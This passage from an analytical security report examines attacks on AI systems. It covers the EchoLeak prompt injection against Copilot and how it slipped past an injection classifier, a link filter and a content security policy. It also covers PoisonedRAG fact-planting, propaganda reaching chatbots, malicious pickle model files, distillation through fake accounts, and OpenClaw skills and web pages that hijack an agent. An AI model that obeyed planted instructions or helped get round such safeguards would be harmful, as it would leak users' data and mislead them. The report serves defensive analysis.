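1. Before anyone asks a question, the platform divides the documents into passages. An encoder turns each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers).
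2. When an employee asks a question, an encoder turns the question into an embedding too.
3. The retriever calculates how similar the question is to each passage and keeps the few with the highest scores, often five.
4. The platform puts those passages into the context window, and the model generates an answer.

One common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position in two embeddings and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the embedding of a question about late deliveries is (0.8, 0.6).

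| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email about late deliveries | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.56 + 0.42 = 0.98 |
| Contract clause on late deliveries | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 |
| Canteen menu | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 |

If the retriever keeps two passages, it picks the email first and the clause second. The score depends on what a passage is about, not who wrote it. An outsider's email therefore ends up in the same context window as the firm's contract, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data there.

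### What happened in Copilot

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not an account at the company. The attacker sent an email that looked like ordinary business text, and it stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material. Hidden instructions in the email made the model put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot.

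Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that everything in Copilot's context was at risk, so a single answer could expose anything Copilot had retrieved to write it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made some repairs by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It states that customers do not need to do anything and that nobody had exploited the flaw.

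EchoLeak is therefore a flaw that a vendor confirmed in a product on sale, which is better evidence than a laboratory experiment, but it is not an incident. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that the product was real but could suggest that there was a victim. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was in a good position to look for signs of an attack. Its customers had much less evidence to examine, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image if a leak had succeeded.

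Opinions differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which prompt injection led to a concrete data leak from a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considered it an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click, whereas in the earlier leaks the attacker received the data when the user clicked a link.

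Copilot still had similar flaws after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one from October 2025 that could also disclose information to an outsider. Microsoft classified it as command injection, the same broad type as EchoLeak, and again knew of no exploitation.

### Ordinary web flaws and a flaw in the model

Microsoft had three safeguards against such an attack, and all three failed. The table follows Reddy and Gujral's account of the attack chain.

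| Step | Safeguard | What went wrong | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context window | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The classifier passed the email as harmless | Peculiar to language models |
| The model follows the email while reading internal files | None that worked | Outside text controlled what the model did with inside data | Peculiar to language models |
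| The answer includes an outside address carrying the data | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed the link | Ordinary: unchecked output |
| The employee's software contacts the address | A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may contact | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on | Ordinary: server-side request forgery |

Server-side request forgery means getting a trusted server to contact an address of the attacker's choosing. Web developers have dealt with this flaw and with unchecked output for years, and the fixes for both are well understood. Reddy and Gujral match every step of the attack to a category in OWASP's 2021 list for web applications. They file the first step under injection, but that match is looser than the others because a language model has no fixed grammar for commands that a filter could check.

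The attack needed both kinds of flaw. Without the web flaws, the confidential details would have stayed on the employee's screen. But if only those flaws had been fixed, a stranger could still have influenced Copilot's answers, for example by making it misreport a contract. Aim Labs called the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company led the model to use data from inside it.

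### Planting false facts

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it instructions, by planting false statements where the retriever can find them. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, Zou and colleagues tested this on a database of 2,681,468 texts. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer for each, and planted five texts per question to support it. Each set of five was about 0.0002% of the database, and the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

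The share of planted texts in the database hardly mattered because the model received only five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of those were planted. The attack also worked 99% of the time on a database of 5.2 million texts and 91% on one of 8.8 million. Adding more clean text gave little protection, as with backdoors in training data.

Retrieving more passages gave some protection, because the extra ones were clean. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. At the engineering firm, the penalty for late delivery might appear in just one clause of one contract, so two false documents could outnumber it. A fact that appears in dozens of the firm's documents would be much harder to displace.

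Zou and colleagues also tested planted instructions, which succeeded 62% of the time on the first database, partly because the retriever found them less often. They also considered instructions easier to detect, citing earlier studies in which detectors caught most of them. They were probably too confident about this, since EchoLeak got past such a detector. A detector that looks for instructions can't catch a false statement that contains none. The team also tried rewording questions and screening for text with unusual perplexity, but neither was an adequate defence.

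The experiment used only models from 2023 or earlier, and even without an attack, the system answered just 70% of the questions on the first database correctly. The attacker also had to know the questions in advance. The results show that planted texts can control an answer once they are in the database, but the experiment did not measure how often attackers manage to put them there.

### The Pravda network

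The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, provides evidence from real use. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Chatbots that search the web use the web as their retrieval store, so the network can add to that store without breaking into anything, just by publishing pages that a search tool will find.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots tested by NewsGuard repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network in 33% of answers. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian Disinformation Floods AI Chatbots, Study Finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez believe the network targets AI models more than human readers. As evidence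 of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputed the figure and the explanation. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The study also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

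The researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 from prompts about equally narrow claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited Pravda sites. False pages are most effective where few correct ones exist, which is the same condition as in the PoisonedRAG experiments but on a larger scale.

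Three larger or more recent tests addressed still other questions. Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine for an automated audit, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) sought out topics without mainstream coverage. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), Nilsson-Julien reported on a test by the British think tank Demos that used claims from a Russian outlet outside the Pravda network.

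| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the network; 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, most of them narrow; 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet; 5 models | 16.6% treated the claim as legitimate or endorsed it |
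| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage; 2 models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions on propaganda and news; 5 models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Much of the difference between the figures comes from what each team counted. GDI included answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims, much closer to the other figures. The choice of questions explains a lot of the remaining difference. Greene and Shapiro found that agreement with Kremlin narratives was rarer still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

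Results also depend on which product is tested. OpenAI told Euronews that it had offered the model in the Demos test only to developers and had since retired it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

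On balance, the Pravda network sometimes shapes answers on obscure subjects, but the larger tests don't support the idea that chatbots regularly repeat its claims. The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist can invent a battle that no reliable outlet will cover, because it never happened, and so create the void that the false story fills. GDI found an example in a reported Russian capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral's eight answers about it ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

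The network's text can also reach an answer through a model's training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. The model that the lab tested had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of those pages existed, so the lab could not show that any model had learned from them. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, the page is more likely to have come from retrieval than from training.

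### Why threat maps treat retrieval separately

OWASP, MITRE, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang each give retrieval its own entry or stage, while NIST includes it under resource control.

One reason to separate retrieval data from training data is that attacks through retrieval data can take effect sooner. A poisoned training document has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, but an email can affect an answer as soon as the platform indexes it. Retrieval attacks can also be fixed sooner because, as DFRLab points out, a chatbot's owner can block a bad site at the moment of retrieval.

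Responsibility also differs, because the engineering firm decides which mailboxes and folders its assistant may search. The firm can also set permissions for each document in the store, but a model's weights don't record which employee may see which fact.

A separate category for retrieval doesn't settle how to classify a particular attack. Reddy and Gujral classified EchoLeak under five entries in OWASP's 2023 list, which had no entry for retrieval. An analyst using the 2026 list would probably still start with prompt injection, even though the email reached the model through the search system.

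### Defences at retrieval

Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot read only what the employee had a right to read. Checking who wrote each text would have been more useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend leaving outside emails out of answers about internal projects unless the employee asks for them, and argue that EchoLeak would then fail "by design". However, they ran no experiments, and their table of defences lists this rule as unable to stop the final leak, presumably because an employee can still ask for outside mail. The rule may also exclude emails that employees need, such as the supplier's email when someone at the engineering firm asks about late deliveries.

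Limits on outgoing links have better support, because the EchoLeak attack had to get around one. Copilot's content security policy blocked direct requests to unknown sites, and the attack succeeded only by going through an approved service. A firm should therefore check whether any service on its approved list will fetch other addresses on request. Willison identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak, and the third is usually the easiest to give up, since few employees need an assistant that loads images from unknown websites.

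Blocking links doesn't stop planted false facts, because the harm comes from the answer itself. Source labels can help if the reader sees them. The platform can add them more reliably than the model, because it has a record of what it fetched, while a model's own warnings are unreliable. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim. Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". In GDI's test, Claude questioned or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 20%. Labels can also be placed inside the context window to tell the model to treat outside text only as information, but they work only if the model follows them. Reddy and Gujral suggest these as well, again without a test.

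Another option is to exclude known bad sources altogether. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to ignore and compared 34 answers with and without it. Pages from those sites turned up in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often, in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The claims may also have spread to sites not on the list, which Lawfare says happens once a false story has saturated fringe outlets.

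## Base models: malicious model files and copying through queries

A malicious model file may do damage before anyone notices, because some files run an attacker's code as soon as someone opens them. Even when developers keep a model's weights on their own servers, a competitor can reproduce much of the model's ability by asking it questions and training another model on the answers.

### How a model file can run code

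During training, a model exists as objects in a computer's memory. Serialization converts those objects into a file that the developer can store or share, and loading the file rebuilds the objects on another machine. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models, warns that some formats allow "arbitrary code execution", which means the file's creator can run any program on the computer that opens it.

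The main problem is pickle, the format for saving objects that is built into the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter carries out in order. Some instructions can call any Python function, including those that run commands on the computer. This lets pickle save almost anything a programmer has created, but the interpreter can't distinguish a function the model needs from one an attacker added. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that specialists have publicised the danger since 2011.

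In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared 15 formats. The table groups the main ones.

| Format | What it stores | Can a file run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its variants | Almost any Python object | Yes, when someone opens it |
| TensorFlow and Keras formats | The model's design and weights | Sometimes, through custom components |
| GGUF and ONNX | The model's design and weights | Zhao's team knew of no way |
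| Safetensors | Weights only | No |

The third row is disputed. JFrog (2025), a company that sells software security tools, reports that some GGUF files can run code when the model produces an answer. It also warns that an attacker can build a backdoor into the model design stored in an ONNX file.

Pickle remains common despite the alternatives. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. Leading open language models such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 come as Safetensors files. But some people who fine-tune and republish these models add a pickle file that records their training settings, so the engineering firm could still receive a pickle file with a version of a well-known model.

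### Malicious uploads and false alarms

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran a scanner built by Zhao's team on its own copy of the Hugging Face hub for more than three months. The scanner found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. Some gave an outsider remote control of the computer, while others stole browser passwords or collected information about the system.

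Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had checked 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is nearly 570 times as many models as Zhao's team found, in a collection about twice the size. Most of the difference arises because Protect AI flags any file that can run code, whatever the code is for. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

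Many pickle-scanning alerts are therefore false alarms. JFrog examined every model on the hub that the scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. One was a test file with a name indicating that it was benign and that any detection would be a false positive.

As with the tests for backdoors, most alarms are false because real threats are rare. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, one of the scanners on the hub, on 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models. It flagged 6.3% of the harmless models and missed 10.7% of the malicious ones. If a firm used it at those rates on 770,000 models, with malicious ones as rare as in Zhao's scan, it would get about 89 correct alerts and 49,000 false ones. Its staff would check about 550 harmless models for each malicious one they found. This estimate is rough because many models on the hub contain no pickle.

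In a press release, JFrog (2025) uses the same number for a different claim, that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of other scanners' false positives. If 960 of 1,000 flagged models were harmless, eliminating 96% of those false alarms would leave about 38, alongside the 40 real threats. This would be a large improvement, but JFrog sells the scanner and is the source of both figures.

Scanners also miss threats. JFrog found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had caught. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two more, which it thought looked like a proof of concept for a new way to evade the scanner. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the disclosure and improved its scanner to recognise threats in damaged pickle files, which can still run code. One of JFrog's examples of a dangerous model only opens the Windows calculator, a standard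 way for researchers to prove that their code ran. Counts of malicious uploads may therefore include demonstrations as well as attacks.

Two other cases provide better evidence of real attacks. The forum post *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, who attacked the company's training runs partly by putting malicious code into saved models. This case directly supports the "realized" grade that MITRE gives to malicious code in model files.

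The other case involved a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, which appeared on Hugging Face in 2026. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) that the page instructed users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the malware. A scan of the model's weights alone would have missed the malware, because it came through the script.

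### CVE-2025-32434

Software can limit what any model file may do as it loads, rather than judge whether the file is malicious. PyTorch, the library that many developers use to build and load models, has a setting called weights_only that does this. It replaces the usual pickle interpreter with one that accepts only a short list of approved functions. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list for each software library by analysing the library's source code. They compared weights_only and PickleBall with two scanners on the same 336 models.

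| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, out of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | Restricted loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Restricted loading stopped every attack in this test, but it also refused many models that people had good reason to use. Its protection depends on the restriction working as intended. PyTorch's documentation had described loading with weights_only as safe, but Ji'an Zhou discovered that a malicious file could still run code with the setting on, according to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025).

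NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 18 April 2025. It gives GitHub's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Weekly Project News dates that release to 29 January, eleven weeks before the public notice, so people who updated promptly were already protected when the notice appeared. The release also turned weights_only on by default, which PyTorch called an important security improvement. The flaw mattered most for careful users of older versions, who had turned the setting on themselves and believed it protected them.

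Other software relied on the setting too. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had turned on weights_only to fix a similar flaw in their product. Their later advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, states that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

CVE-2025-32434 is a confirmed vulnerability with no known incidents. In the GCVE (2025) record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

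In January 2026 PyTorch disclosed a second flaw in the same setting, CVE-2026-24747, also found by Zhou. The restricted interpreter did not properly check some of a file's instructions, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 and lists version 2.10.0 as the fix.

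In an up-to-date version of PyTorch, the weights_only setting still protects users better than unrestricted loading, but many models don't work with it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that weights_only would block under its default rules. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the setting off so that their users' models would load, which leaves those users dependent on scanners and their own judgement.

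### What numbers-only files leave open

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this problem by storing weights as plain numbers. The format has no place for code, so a file cannot call a function and nobody has to check it for malicious code. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support the format's reputation for security.

However, publishers often keep the old pickle file beside the new one. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month in the same survey, and anyone who loads the pickle copy gets no benefit from the new format. The fake Privacy Filter also shows that a repository can contain other dangerous files, such as scripts.

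A backdoor that an attacker has trained into a model with poisoned data survives conversion to Safetensors. The backdoor exists only as a pattern in the weights, which the conversion copies exactly, so a scanner that looks for code will not find it.

A reputable publisher's name is only partial evidence that a model file is safe. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who take over a trusted account with leaked credentials, or register an abandoned name that once belonged to a respected organisation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend digital signatures on model files and isolated environments for loading them. A signature can prove who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model. Isolation limits the damage from malicious code, but it doesn't stop the model from giving false answers once the firm starts using it.

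### Extraction, distillation and stolen weights

Competitors usually can't download the strongest commercial models because the developers don't release the weights, but they can still send the models questions. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large set of questions and trains a second model to give similar answers. Each training step adjusts the second model's weights so that the stronger model's answer becomes a little more probable. The developer needs fewer questions if the service also returns the probabilities the stronger model assigned to other words, rather than only the finished text.

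Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. It becomes model extraction when someone uses it to copy another company's model without permission. Some forms of extraction try to recover the original weights, but distillation produces new weights that imitate the original's behaviour. The copy can have a different size and design, and it may be poor at tasks the questions did not cover.

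Stealing the weight files is a separate attack. The thief must get into the developer's storage by breaking in, bribing an employee or working there. The thief then has an exact copy of the model with all its abilities, including those that someone copying it through queries would not have thought to test.

| | Malicious model file | Copying through queries | Theft of weight files |
|---|---|---|---|
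| Attacker's gain | Control of the victim's computer | A model with similar abilities | An exact copy |
| Route | The victim opens the file | Ordinary questions from genuine or false accounts | A break-in or an insider |
| Faulty component | The file, and sometimes the loading software | Perhaps only the account checks | Whatever let the thief reach the files |
| Main defences | Safer formats, patches, scanners | Account checks, usage limits, contracts | Access controls, encryption, monitoring of staff and servers |

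### Anthropic's account of copying

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, acceptable replacements for politically sensitive answers |
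| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and small amounts of this reasoning can be useful for training.

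Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reports that the companies got access through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of fake accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network used more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence". Its evidence included network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

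This account is detailed and comes from the company best placed to see the traffic, but Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the campaigns to argue for American limits on chip exports to China. Its figures for the number of exchanges are probably more reliable than its claims about their effect. Anthropic asserts that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities copied from American models, but it offers no comparison of models trained with and without Claude's answers, which would be needed to test that claim.

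### Defence when every question looks normal

Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. An employee at the engineering firm might send a very similar prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

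Per-account limits are a weak defence against this. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. A daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have let those accounts send 24 million in a day, more than the three campaigns sent in total. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

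Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fake customers had exploited most often. These measures can inconvenience honest users. For example, a university class could look coordinated because its students share a payment method and work on the same assignment. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. It has not reported how well any of these defences work.

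A contract can forbid customers from training competing models on the model's answers. To enforce it, the provider has to find out who the customer is, then pursue a company that may be in another country and may have bought access through a reseller. By then the copier has the answers, and closing the account does not remove what its model has learned from them.

### Security breach or breach of terms

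News reports used stronger legal language than Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote that the companies had "illicitly" extracted Claude's abilities, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) changed this to "illegally". Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that the companies had "violated corporate law", but also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

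There is a good case that copying Claude through queries is only a breach of terms. Claude's answers are the product Anthropic sells, and the model works as designed when it gives them. If Anthropic changed its terms to let customers train competing models, a genuine customer could do so openly. Malware in a model file would still be an attack under any terms of service.

But the campaigns Anthropic describes also defeated a security control, because they used false accounts to get around restrictions on who could use the service and from where, much as an attacker might use a stolen password. Moonshot's later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning are even closer to an ordinary breach of confidentiality if Anthropic was withholding that reasoning from users.

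According to Anthropic, then, this was a breach of both contract and security, though the security failure was in the account checks, not the model. A customer with a genuine account who secretly trained a rival model on the answers would break the contract without breaching security. This distinction affects how analysts should record such cases. "Model extraction" describes what Anthropic lost, but there would be no faulty version of Claude to enter in the CVE list. An incident record with only that label would also omit the false accounts, which are the part of the problem that Anthropic can most directly fix.

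## Deployment platforms: OpenClaw and Ray

The account checks that failed to stop the copying of Claude are part of the deployment platform. Other attackers have taken over the computers that AI systems run on. Two open-source products have a long public record of such problems: OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread very quickly in early 2026, and Ray, a framework that divides AI work among many computers. Researchers demonstrated most of the early attacks on OpenClaw, but criminals had been breaking into Ray installations for more than six months before anyone reported it.

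### A personal agent with its user's permissions

OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, according to SecurityWeek. On 14 February 2026 its developer, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that the project collected more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so this figure measures interest rather than installations.

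The agent can browse the web, read and write files, send email, shop and take screenshots, and it connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud (SiliconANGLE, *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, 2026). A program called the gateway links the agent to the user's control page. OpenClaw's configuration file holds credentials for the services the user has connected.

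Users can add abilities to the agent by downloading "skills" from ClawHub, a public directory. A skill is a text file of instructions that the agent follows with the user's permissions (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). A skill for expenses, for example, might describe how to read a receipt and which spreadsheet to fill in. In February 2026, skills ran with all of the agent's privileges and could write directly into its long-term memory (MITRE, 2026).

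The danger of OpenClaw depends heavily on how it is set up. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists conditions that matter, including whether several people share the agent, whether outsiders can message it and whether it uses a browser already logged in to the user's accounts.

### MITRE's four cases

On 9 February 2026 MITRE published a rapid investigation of four cases.

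| Date | What researchers did | What they could reach | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of control pages open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container | Exposed installation |
| 26 January | Published a skill with hidden malicious instructions | The computer of anyone who used the skill | Malicious add-on |
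| 1 February | Showed that one click on a link could hand over the agent | The whole host computer | Ordinary software flaw |
| 3 February | Hid instructions in a web page that the agent read | Lasting remote control of the agent | Prompt injection |

MITRE calls these cases incidents, but researchers carried out all four, and it names no criminal or victim in any of them. The open control pages come closest to a real incident because they were already on the public internet when the researcher found them.

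MITRE matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques and combined the results in one graph. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls techniques "chokepoints" when attackers rely on them across different routes, so blocking one should interrupt several kinds of attack. The most common chokepoints were direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. In the one-click attack, for instance, an intruder could change the configuration so that OpenClaw stopped asking the user to confirm its actions.

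Four cases are a small sample, and they reflect what researchers chose to try. MITRE also uses a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, although its maturity grades ignore frequency. Its advice is weakest on changes to an agent's configuration, one of the chokepoints where defenders might need it most. For these changes, MITRE's table of defences has only the note "Still Under Investigation".

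MITRE reports seven new techniques that it considers unique to OpenClaw, but its table lists 14 without marking the new ones. Several are clearly older. ATLAS had included exfiltration through an agent's tools since September 2025, and Drive-by Compromise and Escape to Host share their names with long-established ATT&CK techniques. MITRE also states that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". MITRE may have meant that seven were new to ATLAS. In an entry such as Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker pursues an old aim, deleting someone's data, through a tool the agent is allowed to use.

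### How attackers could get in

CVE-2026-25253 was an ordinary web flaw. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, then sent the user's access token there, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Even users who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own computer were vulnerable, because their browser made the connection. CVE-2026-24763 was a flaw in the sandbox, which is supposed to isolate the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. Aviatrix, a security company, reports that OpenClaw handled a system setting unsafely, which let an attacker insert commands. Both flaws have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and version 2026.1.29 fixed them.

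The developers released that version on 29 January, less than 24 hours after the first report of CVE-2026-25253, according to Admin By Request, another security company. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation of the flaw.

There is better evidence that criminals use malicious skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes several, including two that stole data from Macs. An earlier audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious entries among 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or about 12%. Zhao's team found about one malicious model in 7,700 on Hugging Face. The two teams may have used different standards, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ClawHub was much riskier to download from.

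Download counts are less informative. The researchers in MITRE's January case exploited weaknesses in the directory's software to make their skill look trustworthy, and its count passed 4,000 within an hour. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills that Zenity's researchers discovered. That total doesn't show how many people used a skill while it was harmful, because the attackers had copied existing skills and added the credential-stealing code later.

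Marketplaces have difficulty catching changes made after a skill is published. Hoppe describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed the content at that address. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026) states that its scanner examines a skill's files without running them, so this type of scan would find only the address. Hoppe cautions that the firm sells security products and that some details of its account are self-reported.

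Prompt injection does not require a software flaw or a malicious download. In MITRE's February case, researchers from HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script, which added instructions to its future system prompts. OpenClaw's memory made lasting effects more likely because, according to MITRE, it stored web text, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. A sentence from a malicious page could therefore influence the agent weeks later.

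### What the counts measure

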